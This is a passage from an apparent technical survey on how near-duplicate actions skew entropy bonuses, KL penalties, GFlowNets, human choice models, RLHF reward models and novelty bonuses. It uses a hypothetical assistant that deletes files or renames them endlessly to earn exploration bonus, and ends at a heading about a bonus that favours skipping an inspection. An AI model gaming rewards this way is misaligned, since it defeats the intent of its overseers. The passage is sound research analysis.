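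In another of their examples, an agent can either leave a state or take one of n loops back to it. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 and α is again 0.5. The probability of leaving on each move is 1 − n exp(−2), which is 86% with one loop and 5% with seven. With eight loops, choosing among them at random earns a bonus of 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04, per move. This outweighs the −1 reward, so if later rewards aren't discounted, the agent does best by looping forever.

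Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing α by the logarithm of the number of available actions, so that the largest possible bonus is the same in every state. In the example with n exits, the agent then takes the direct route a third of the time, whatever n is. They also tested an agent that had to cross a grid to the opposite corner, where each extra dimension adds two possible moves. With the ordinary bonus, the agent took very long to cross above six dimensions, while with the corrected bonus it stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

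This correction makes the strength of the bonus consistent between states, but duplicates within a state still have an effect. For the assistant with α = 0.5, it gives deletion a probability of 20% when there is one command and 4% when there are twenty. Splitting the command now makes deletion less likely instead of more likely, because the formula counts each near-duplicate as a separate action.

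Some safety work relies on controllers being drawn to states with many actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) argues that an entropy bonus keeps a controller away from states where safety constraints rule out many of its actions, since fewer actions allow less entropy. The controller therefore tends to turn away from a hazard before it gets close. But this assumes that the number of actions fairly measures room to manoeuvre. If a robot has four different moves in an open field and twenty near-duplicates of one move at the edge of a cliff, the largest possible bonus is α ln 4 in the field and α ln 20 at the edge.

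For language models, the possible actions at each step are all the tokens in the vocabulary. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the probabilities for the first token of a model's answers before and after training with an entropy bonus. Before training, meaningful tokens had almost all the probability. Afterwards, the distribution was nearly uniform, and many of the most likely tokens were meaningless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 11.5 nats, whereas the entropy over ten sensible tokens is at most 2.3. The paper proposes encouraging exploration only within a small set of likely tokens.

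### Entropy and divergence over classes

The chain rules for entropy and KL divergence show how much of each comes from differences between classes and how much from differences within them. For entropy,

H(outputs) = H(classes) + average H within classes

and for the divergence between a policy and a reference distribution,

KL(outputs) = KL(classes) + average KL within classes

The averages weight each class by its probability under the policy. None of the terms can be negative.

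In the previous example, the assistant asks with probability 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over twenty delete commands. Its entropy over outputs is 2.71, of which 0.61 comes from the choice between asking and deleting and 2.10 from the choice among commands. An assistant that always deletes the file, using each command equally often, has a higher entropy over outputs, 3.00, but zero entropy over classes. High entropy over outputs therefore guarantees nothing about entropy over classes unless one also knows how large the classes are.

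Something similar happens when robots learn to rotate objects. Their policies often output a vector of numbers, which the software converts into a rotation, and different vectors can produce similar rotations. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that stronger entropy bonuses led policies to output larger vectors without making the rotations more varied. Because the software limits the angle of each rotation, the larger vectors made the direction of rotation steadier.

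By contrast, the KL divergence over classes is never larger than the KL divergence over outputs, so a small divergence over outputs guarantees a small one over classes for every partition, including ones nobody has thought of. By Pinsker's inequality, no class's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than √(KL/2). If the divergence over outputs is 0.02, the probability of deletion can differ by at most 0.10, however many delete commands there are.

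This guarantee still allows large relative increases in the probability of rare classes. A divergence of 0.02 allows the probability of a harmful class to rise from 0.1% to about 1.2%, a twelvefold increase. A quantilizer limits that factor directly, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average of its logarithm.

A penalty over outputs can also be stricter than necessary. If the reference distribution uses ten wordings of the question equally often and the policy always uses one of them, both always ask the question, but the divergence over outputs is ln 10, or about 2.3. The system is then penalized for a change in wording that may not matter to anyone.

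### When a flawed reward scores the copies differently

The cancellation under a reference penalty requires near-duplicates to have equal rewards. In practice, the reward often comes from a learned model that predicts human ratings. The model's errors may vary with wording, so one delete command may score higher than another that does the same thing.

A quantilizer's safety bound still holds despite these errors. Some copies of an action may now rank above the cut-off and others below it, so the total probability of the class can change. But that total can't exceed the class's reference probability divided by q, because each copy's probability is at most its own reference probability divided by q.

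Under a reference penalty, errors in the reward estimates can raise the probability of a class with many members. The class's weight is its reference probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over its members, where r is the estimated reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the exponential gets steeper as r grows, overrating a copy adds more weight than underrating it by the same amount removes. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their effect on a class with many equally probable copies is about the same as adding σ²/(2β) to its reward. With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, this is 0.25. A class with a single member doesn't reliably gain this advantage, because its one score is as likely to be too low as too high.

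Picking the highest-scoring entry on a list is much less robust to duplicates. Suppose the true value of deletion is 1 lower than that of asking, and each entry's score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. With one delete command on the list, deletion wins 24% of the time. With twenty, it wins 78% of the time, because only one of them has to score higher than asking. If all twenty commands have the same error, the extra commands give deletion no advantage.

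Drawing N samples from a trusted distribution and keeping the one with the highest reward is safer than searching the whole list of actions. If a class of equivalent actions has probability p under that distribution, the chance that any sample belongs to it is at most Np, and it can't be chosen unless one does. A harmful class with probability 0.01 is therefore chosen less than 10% of the time when N is 10, even if it contains a thousand wordings and all of them are given too high a reward.

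### Experiments with redundant actions

In 2021, Baram and colleagues tested a version of the entropy bonus that merges redundant actions. In an environment without chance, the ordinary bonus for taking action a is −ln π(a). They replaced it with

−ln [π(a) + η(a)]

where η(a) is the total probability of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. This is the entropy bonus that the system would get if each set of redundant actions were a single action.

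To compute η without having to predict the result of every action, the researchers trained a model that takes the states before and after a move and estimates which action was taken. If several actions get a nonzero probability, they are redundant. In environments with chance, the full bonus would also include the environment's randomness. The researchers left that part out because it would attract the system to unpredictable places even if its actions had no influence there.

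The first test used a small world of four rooms. The agent started at the bottom right, the goal was at the top left, and each attempt ended after 100 steps. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but its list of actions contained n copies of "right". With 35 copies, choosing uniformly from the list would move the agent right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. As n grew, soft actor-critic, a standard method with an entropy bonus, stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start. The version with the modified bonus still reached it. This is strong evidence that duplicates cause the failure, since nothing else in the world changed with n.

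They then ran tests on Atari 2600 video games. In games with few actions, they made every pair of consecutive actions a single action, which increased the number of actions from 4 to 16 in *Breakout* and from 6 to 36 in three others. Many of these pairs have the same result. In several games, a standard learning method gained nothing from the longer actions, while a method that accounted for redundancy did better. Unlike the modified bonus, this method also records the result of each action for every action it judges equivalent, so some of the improvement may come from learning more from each move rather than from exploring more evenly.

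The modified bonus substantially improved the performance of simulated robots that earned a reward only after travelling a certain distance, but made little difference when robots earned rewards continuously. That fits the explanation, because a robot that gets constant feedback depends less on exploration. But the researchers did not add duplicates to these tasks, so the results are weaker evidence than those from the four rooms test.

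### Generative flow networks

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects piece by piece and are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for tasks such as drug design. In drug design, the reward only roughly predicts how well a molecule will work, so chemists want to test a varied batch of good candidates rather than many versions of the highest-scoring one.

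Earlier methods, including reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, have a problem with objects that can be built in more than one order. Each order is a different sequence of actions, and these methods treat every sequence as a separate item. If n(x) sequences lead to object x, which has reward R(x), then

probability of x ∝ n(x) R(x)

when it should be proportional to R(x) alone. The sequences act as copies of the object. Bengio and colleagues point out that this bias can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, so larger molecules become far more likely than smaller ones. If the parts of a molecule could be added in any order, there would be 120 ways to add five parts and more than 3.6 million ways to add ten.

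GFlowNets correct this by treating probability like water flowing through pipes. The water enters at the empty object, flows along the possible actions, and leaves at the finished objects. The amount leaving each finished object must equal its reward, and at every unfinished object the inflow must equal the outflow. At each step, the system chooses an action with probability proportional to the flow along it. If many routes lead to a finished object, their combined flow still equals its reward.

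*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three small molecules. Two can each be built in one way, and the third in two ways. If all three have equal rewards, an ordinary entropy bonus gives the third a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, while a GFlowNet gives each 1/3.

They also prove that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus produces the right probabilities if one first corrects the reward. To do this, one chooses a probability distribution over the possible previous steps at each point, then adds to the reward α times the logarithm of the probability these distributions give to the route taken. For the third molecule, giving its two routes equal probability subtracts α ln 2 from the reward, which cancels the α ln 2 that the two copies would have added.

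GFlowNets can still go wrong if different actions at a single step give the same result. Chemists and computer scientists represent molecules as graphs, which are points (nodes) joined by lines. Suppose a partly built graph has three interchangeable nodes. Adding a new node to any of them gives the same graph, but the software treats these as three actions with three different results. The flow into the new graph is then three times as large as it should be. This is known as the equivalent-action problem, and the example comes from *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024).

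The direct solution is to compare all the resulting graphs and add up the probabilities of actions that lead to the same one, but this is slow for large graphs. Ma and colleagues tried replacing the comparison with numerical fingerprints, which they tested on about 2.5 million combinations of actions and graphs with up to seven nodes. One common fingerprint misidentified the equivalent actions in 40% of cases. A second made 38 errors in total. A combination of three fingerprints made none, but took more than twice as long as the second.

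*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) gives an exact correction that doesn't require comparing graphs at each step. A symmetry of a graph is a rearrangement of its nodes that keeps all the connections the same, including the one that moves nothing. The paper proves that when a model builds graphs node by node, ignoring the fact that some actions are equivalent divides each finished graph's effective reward by its number of symmetries. Multiplying the reward by that number restores the right probabilities. The proof requires the model to treat interchangeable nodes identically, as standard neural networks for graphs do.

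To check this, they trained models to connect six separate nodes by adding lines. There are 112 different connected graphs of this kind, and each had a reward of 1, so the total flow should have been 112. The uncorrected model learned a total of 26,706, almost exactly the 26,704 connected graphs there are if the nodes are numbered and each distinct numbering counts as a different graph. A simple chain of six nodes has 360 such numberings, while the graph in which every node is connected to every other has only one. The uncorrected model should therefore produce the chain about 360 times as often, although the two have the same reward. After correction, all 112 graphs were equally likely, and the learned total was 112.

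The bias can reverse when a model builds molecules from ready-made fragments. A symmetrical fragment has many equivalent places to attach the next one, so more of the available actions use it and the model chooses it too often. The correction for this case also divides the reward by the number of symmetries of each fragment. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, appeared 5,220 times in 5,000 molecules from an uncorrected model, and 1,042 times with the correction.

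The correction had a much smaller effect on the usual measures of success. For molecules built from fragments, the average reward of the best ones rose from 0.941 to 0.952, and a standard diversity score rose from 0.877 to 0.879. For molecules built atom by atom, the rewards barely changed. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because symmetrical molecules tended to have lower rewards in that task, so the uncorrected model's bias against them did little to reduce its rewards.

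Language models usually avoid the bias from multiple routes because, as Deleu and colleagues note, writing a sequence token by token leaves only one route to each finished sequence. But a GFlowNet that produced commands in proportion to their rewards would still give twenty equally rewarded delete commands with the same effect a combined probability twenty times that of one. To correct this as Kim and colleagues did for graphs, a developer would need to know how many commands have the same effect, and there is no general formula for counting them.

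## Similar options in models of human choice and preference

A system that learns people's preferences from their behavior needs a model of how people choose. The most common one is the Boltzmann model. It has the same form as a policy trained with an entropy bonus, so duplicate options distort it in the same way. It predicts that a person will do something more often merely because there are more ways to do it, so a system that relies on it can misinterpret the person's choices.

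### Luce's rule and the two buses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the general version of this model in 1959. Each option o has a positive value v(o), and a person chooses it with probability

P(o) = v(o) / (total value of all the available options)

If v(o) equals exp(R(o)), where R(o) is the option's reward, this is the Boltzmann model, which economists call the logit model.

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in its paint. The paint gives drivers no reason to switch, so the more sensible prediction is that half of commuters will still drive and the rest will split between the two buses. Under Luce's rule, however, the three options have equal values, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the same numbers.

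The economist Gérard Debreu criticized Luce's rule on these grounds in 1960, as *Debreu's choice model* recounts. His example used musical recordings, and the bus version is usually credited to another economist, Daniel McFadden.

The premise that fails is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is available. Driving and the blue bus start out equally likely, so under IIA they must remain equally likely after the red bus arrives. But half of the blue bus's passengers would switch to the red bus and hardly any drivers would, so the ratio of drivers to blue bus passengers should double.

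Luce's rule can be derived from a model of individual tastes, and the derivation shows where the mistake comes from. Suppose each traveller's liking for an option is a reward that everyone shares plus a random personal amount, and each traveller picks the option with the highest total. If the personal amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly Luce's rule. But the personal amounts for the two buses aren't independent, because someone who hates buses hates them in both colours. Drawing an independent amount for each bus gives bus travel two chances to be the favourite.

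### Nests and attributes

Nested logit models correct this by letting the personal amounts for similar options move together. The modeller puts similar options into a group, called a nest. If a nest contains k equally good options with reward R, its total weight is

k^μ exp(R)

where μ is a number between 0 and 1. At μ = 1 this is Luce's rule, and as μ approaches 0 the whole nest counts as a single option. With two buses and μ = 0.5, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + √2), or 41%. The modeller can estimate μ from data but has to decide which options belong together.

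Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed an alternative called the attribute rule. A person first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with probability proportional to its value, and then picks among the options that have this attribute. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2, a person choosing between one bus and the train picks the bus 60% of the time. With three buses available, the person picks each bus 20% of the time and the train 40% of the time. No version of Luce's rule can produce this pattern, in which the train is the most popular of the four options but less popular than any one bus when only those two are available.

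An option can also duplicate a set of options. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two smaller airlines each fly to one of them. The traveller doesn't care which airline she uses, so the two small airlines together duplicate the large one, though neither does alone. She chooses the large airline three-quarters of the time when only one of the small ones is available, and half the time when both are. Luce's rule would put the second figure at 3/5.

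Gul and colleagues call two options, or two sets of options, duplicates for a person if replacing one with the other never changes the probability that she chooses anything else. Whether the buses are duplicates therefore depends on the passenger, since someone who loves red will treat them as different. Given a sufficiently varied collection of options, the attribute rule is the only rule that ignores duplicates and preserves independence among options with no attributes in common. An observer with such a collection could work out which attributes matter to the person from how often she chooses each option. The proof requires several options for each attribute that have that attribute and no other, and real data rarely include these.

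### Learning a goal from one choice

An observer can infer a person's goal from their behaviour by using a model of choice to estimate how probable the person's action would be under each possible goal. The observer favours the goals that make the action more probable, and duplicate options change these probabilities.

Suppose the assistant watches a user who can either keep an old file or delete it. The assistant considers it equally likely that she wants the file gone, so that deleting has a reward of 2 and keeping a reward of 0, or that she doesn't care, so that both have a reward of 0. She then deletes the file. If there is only one delete command, the Boltzmann model gives her action a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. The probability that she wanted the file gone therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

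With twenty delete commands, the one she typed has a probability of 0.050 if she wants the file gone and 0.048 if she doesn't care, so the probability that she wants it gone rises only to 51%. The assistant learns almost nothing because the model predicts that even an indifferent user would delete the file 95% of the time. If she keeps the file, the assistant instead draws too strong a conclusion. The probability that she doesn't care is then 88%, whereas the same behaviour would give 81% with one delete command.

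Robots that learn from people face this problem constantly, because there are infinitely many slightly different ways to move an arm from one place to another. Some motions have many close neighbours, while others, such as squeezing between two obstacles, have few. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model for such cases. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It gives a trajectory ξ, meaning a complete path of motion, a probability density

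p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ)

where D(ξ) is the density of similar trajectories, found by adding up the similarity of ξ to every possible trajectory. The similarity of two trajectories is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between their features, such as how close each comes to an obstacle, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If twenty trajectories have identical features and no other neighbours, each has twenty times the density of a lone trajectory, so together they have the weight of one. The choice of σ matters. A tiny σ merges only trajectories with practically identical features. A huge σ makes all trajectories equally similar, so that the density cancels out and the Boltzmann model returns. Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically, by choosing the value that best fitted the spread of a sample of trajectories.

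### Do people choose this way?

To find out whether people behave more like LESS or the Boltzmann model, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a short route around an obstacle on a grid. The control version had two good routes, one to the left and one to the right, that were mirror images of each other. A third route went through the obstacle to catch participants who weren't paying attention, and three people failed this check. The other version added two more routes on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the original right-hand route. Each person saw only one version.

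In the control version, 47.5% of people chose left. From this figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will choose left once there are three routes on the right. LESS treats those three routes as one and predicts that the share will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

Only 37 people contributed to the 41% figure, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. The result is good evidence that adding similar routes matters less than the Boltzmann model predicts, but it does not show that such routes have no effect. A nested model with μ of about 0.24 would match the 41%. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

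Bobu and colleagues then tested how well a robot could infer preferences with each model. In a simulated grid with two objects, the robot had to learn whether a person wanted it to stay close to each object or keep away. Some simulated people chose routes according to LESS and others according to the Boltzmann model, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each. Each model gave better inferences when the simulated people followed it. The case for using LESS therefore depends on real people behaving as it predicts, and the evidence for that is the small route study. LESS also did better when the simulated people judged similarity by two features that the robot didn't take into account, although in the worst case such features could remove its advantage.

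In the last test, 12 people guided a real robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to a table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. A robot cannot compare a demonstration with every possible trajectory, so it uses a random sample. Bobu and colleagues repeated each inference with ten different samples and measured how much the results varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, but the body task did not.

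When the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, the Boltzmann model became the more consistent one. They attribute this to the way demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominate its inferences, since a pool from 12 people is likely to contain some of these whichever sample the robot draws. If those demonstrations are misleading, however, the Boltzmann model will reach the same wrong answer every time. Nobody knew the participants' exact preferences, so the experiment could not show which model was right more often.

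### Reward models trained on longer lists

Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that get high rewards. The reward model normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options:

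P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

When people compare only two responses, no third response can take a share of the votes. With a longer list, similar responses can split the votes between them, as in the bus example. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally good responses that 60% of people like and a third that the other 40% prefer. The first two get 30% of the choices each, and the third gets 40%. A reward model based on Luce's rule then gives the highest reward to the third response, even though most people like it less.

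They demonstrated this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges, with instructions that made it choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training example contained one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example contained one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, because each informative answer got only about 23% of the choices while the short one got 30%.

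The failure is more likely when the starting model writes many popular responses. In the simulations, 60% of people preferred one type of response, and the starting model produced that type 80% of the time. Among lists of four responses that contain both types, the popular type makes up 66% of the responses on average. People choose it from these lists only 60% of the time, so training shifts the model toward the unpopular type.

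Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a long list into several pairwise comparisons might help, but the most obvious conversion does not. It counts the chosen response as beating each of the others. In the example, the third response then beats the first in 40% of cases and loses to it in 30%, so it still gets the higher reward.

Some training methods fail even with lists of two. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the variety of people's preferences, treats the probability of each text as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. If each has ten wordings, the trained model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has a hundred wordings and the first still has ten, the first idea's share falls to 13%, because the method fixes the ratio between the probabilities of individual texts, and the second idea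 has more texts. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since there are more ways to word a long message than a short one.

### Clones in elections

Standard reward models trained on pairwise comparisons have a less visible problem, which voting theorists had already studied. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion called independence of clones. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, even if they aren't equally good. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins.

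The Borda count fails this test. It gives a candidate one point from each voter for every candidate that the voter ranks lower. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by three points to two. Now add B2, a slightly worse version of B that every voter ranks just below it. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, B2, and two rank them B, B2, A. A gets two points from each of the first three voters, for 6 points. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for 7 points. B now wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A and B relative to each other.

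If voters could not tell B and B2 apart and split the points between them, B would get only 4.5 and A would still win. But exact clones can change the result when there are three different options, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show for reward models. In their example, 40% of people prefer a to b and b to c, 30% prefer c to a and a to b, and 30% prefer b to c and c to a. People choose with some randomness, according to the Bradley-Terry model. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Adding up each option's win rates, with 0.50 for a comparison with itself or an exact clone, gives these totals:

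| Option | Total without a clone | Total with a clone of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Cloning c makes b the winner because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c. Someone who wanted b to win would do better to add copies of c than copies of b. Adding a clone of b would raise a's total to 2.23 but b's to only 2.00.

These totals matter because the standard reward model ranks options in the same order. Its training method looks for the rewards that best predict the observed choices, with a small penalty on large rewards. If λ is the strength of the penalty, r(x) is the reward of option x, and the data include every pair equally often, then

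average win rate of x = λ r(x) + (average win rate of x predicted by the rewards)

An option with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher reward. If everyone had the same tastes, one set of rewards could match every pair, and clones would make little difference. In the example, no set of rewards can match all three pairs, because the majority preferences form a cycle. The rewards are a compromise between the pairs, and each copy of c gives the comparisons with c more weight.

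### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues require a reward-learning method to be robust to approximate clones, which is stricter than requiring the winner to stay the same. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding an option within ε of an existing one changes no existing option's reward by more than δ. The new option's reward must also be within δ of the reward of the option it resembles. The requirement applies when the win rates in the data match those in the population.

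They proved that the standard method fails this requirement, using the example with a, b and c. Merging the data for exact clones would solve the problem in that example, but language models seldom write the same text twice, so a useful method must also handle approximate clones.

Their solution weights each response by how unusual it is. It treats all possible responses as points in an embedding space. Each response in the data has a Voronoi cell, which is the region of points closer to it than to any other response in the data. The response's weight is its cell's share of the whole space, and a comparison between two responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

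In their worked example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and there are responses at three of its corners. The responses at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has a weight of 0.25. Adding a near-clone of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
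| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the original's weight moves to the clone, because the original is confined to a corner. Together they have a weight of 0.420, slightly more than the original had alone. As the clone gets closer to the original, their combined weight approaches 0.375. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided people's true rewards do not change abruptly between similar responses.

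They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each description focused on food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini also simulated three groups of judges, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose preferences among the topics formed the same kind of circle. One set of 1,000 comparisons used only these three topics. A second set of the same size added restaurants, which is nearly the same topic as food. With the standard method, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

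The experiment shows that the effect can occur with realistic text and neural networks, but not how often it occurs. Procaccia and colleagues chose the groups and topics to produce the effect, and they say that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so sharply by topic. Their theorems also assume many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice each response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping responses by common features first, so that each group has enough comparisons. This would partition the responses, and they leave open how the choice of groups would affect the results.

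The weights also depend on what counts as the whole space. The main experiment used a high-dimensional cube, which the researchers admit may include many points that correspond to no reasonable answer. A second space, restricted to points nearer the actual responses, gave similar results. Still, a strange response far from all the others can have a large cell, and therefore a large weight, only because nothing else is near it, which is the opposite of the risk posed by clones.

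Removing the influence of clones does not guarantee correct rewards. Procaccia and colleagues also proved that when people differ, no method can always recover their average reward from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. For example, two populations can both choose a over b a third of the time. In the first, everyone mildly prefers b. In the second, half the people strongly prefer b and the rest mildly prefer a. The data are identical, but the average preference for b is much stronger in the second population.

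Another approach replaces the Borda-like ranking with a different voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses maximal lotteries, which choose an option at random with probabilities set so that no other option would beat the lottery by majority vote on average. In a test with synthetic preferences, standard RLHF almost always chose the majority's favourite, B, over R when these were the only options. Adding a third option, G, made RLHF choose R almost every time, while the maximal lottery kept choosing B. Adding exact clones of an option also leaves the rule's result intact, because the clones tie with each other and have the same results against everything else. They can therefore share the original's probability without giving any other option an advantage.

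## Novelty bonuses and the counts they depend on

Developers use novelty bonuses, which reward a system for reaching unfamiliar states, when the ordinary reward comes too seldom to learn from, as when a robot earns nothing until it finds its way out of a maze. The classic version counts visits. On the Nth visit to a state,

bonus = β / √N

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The bonus fades as a state becomes familiar, so the system moves on. But this works only if the software recognizes the state when the system returns to it.

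Suppose developers let the assistant explore a test computer and give it this bonus for every screen it opens. One screen is a help page whose text never changes, and the assistant opens it 100 times. Its total bonus depends on how the software labels these visits:

| Labels for the 100 visits | Total bonus |
|---|---|
| One label | 18.6 |
| 25 labels, four visits each | 69.6 |
| A new label every time | 100 |

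The total for one label is 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 and so on, up to 1/√100. If the page had 25 background pictures that appeared in turn, and the software counted each as a different screen, it would use 25 labels. Each picture would then earn 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50, or about 2.8. A clock on the page showing seconds would produce a new label every time.

Opening 100 different screens for the first time also earns 100, so with the clock, the assistant gains nothing by leaving the help page. It earns less by leaving if new screens take several steps to reach.

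A total of n visits under one label earns a bonus of about 2√n. If those visits are spread evenly over k labels, and each label gets many visits, the total bonus is about 2√(kn). Splitting a state into k near-duplicates therefore multiplies the total bonus by roughly √k.

### Pseudo-counts

Exact counts are of little use when states hardly ever repeat. In a video game, two screens may differ only in the position of a passing car, but both count as new under an exact count. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the exact count with a pseudo-count in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). They calculated it from a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far.

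If ρ is the model's probability for a screen and ρ′ is its probability after the model has seen that screen once more, then

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula gives the count that would produce the same change in probability. If an agent has seen a screen N times among n screens, the screen's share is N/n, and one more sighting makes it (N + 1)/(n + 1). Setting these shares equal to the probabilities before and after the sighting and solving for N gives the formula. A sighting that raises the probability from 2% to 3% implies a pseudo-count of about 2, while one that raises it from 2% to 2.01% implies about 196.

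Bellemare and colleagues checked this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken crossed 1,285 times, with the cars in different places each time. The pseudo-count was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, though it was only a fraction of the true number. They also added the bonus to an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with so few rewards that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

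A pseudo-count still depends on a rule for sameness, but the rule is now implicit in the density model. A model that treats each digit of the help page's clock separately will soon have been trained on every digit in every position, so it will treat a new time as familiar, whereas a model that memorizes whole screens will treat every new time as a new screen.

### The noisy television

Some novelty bonuses don't use counts. A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for observations that its model of the world predicted badly. These errors usually shrink with practice, so the bonus fades much as a count bonus does. But truly random observations stay hard to predict, so the bonus for them doesn't fade. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing random static and never leaves it.

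Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in practice in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. It never got there without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to get there every time. When they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

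A later experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) isolates the role of the labels. The researchers put an agent on a grid of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 pixels. Half the squares always showed the same pattern, each its own, while the rest showed a random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how badly the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

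One of the bonuses tested, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network and treats a poor copy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. When the input was the agent's position, the final error was 2.22, slightly better than the 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. When the input was the random pattern, the error was 6.84. The bonus method was the same in both cases, but in the second, each new pattern made a familiar square look new.

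The same confusion can distort measures of exploration. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a test in which an agent with an RND bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a set goal. The RND agent covered 91% of the possible states and the other agent covered 36%, but the television's variations counted as separate states, so the higher figure partly reflects time spent watching noise.

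### Variation that the agent makes itself

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) points out that noise can be present in certain places whatever the agent does, or the agent can cause it. An agent can also produce endless variation without any noise. On the test computer, for example, the assistant could save an empty file as "1", then rename it "2", "3" and so on, and each name would make a new screen.

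A count bonus treats all of these the same way, because it depends only on how often a label has appeared. If the help page picks one of its 25 pictures at random each time, 100 visits produce a total bonus of about 67 on average. If the assistant can choose the picture, it can show each one four times for a total of 70. If it renames a file 100 times, the total is 100. A prediction-error bonus would continue for the random pictures but would soon stop for the file names, since the assistant can predict what it is about to type.

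Developers can look for sources of noise in an environment and remove them before training. Variation that the agent produces is harder to remove, because the agent may need the actions that produce it for useful work. This problem always arises with a language model rewarded for novel text, because the model writes everything that the reward counts.

### A bonus that favors skipping an inspection

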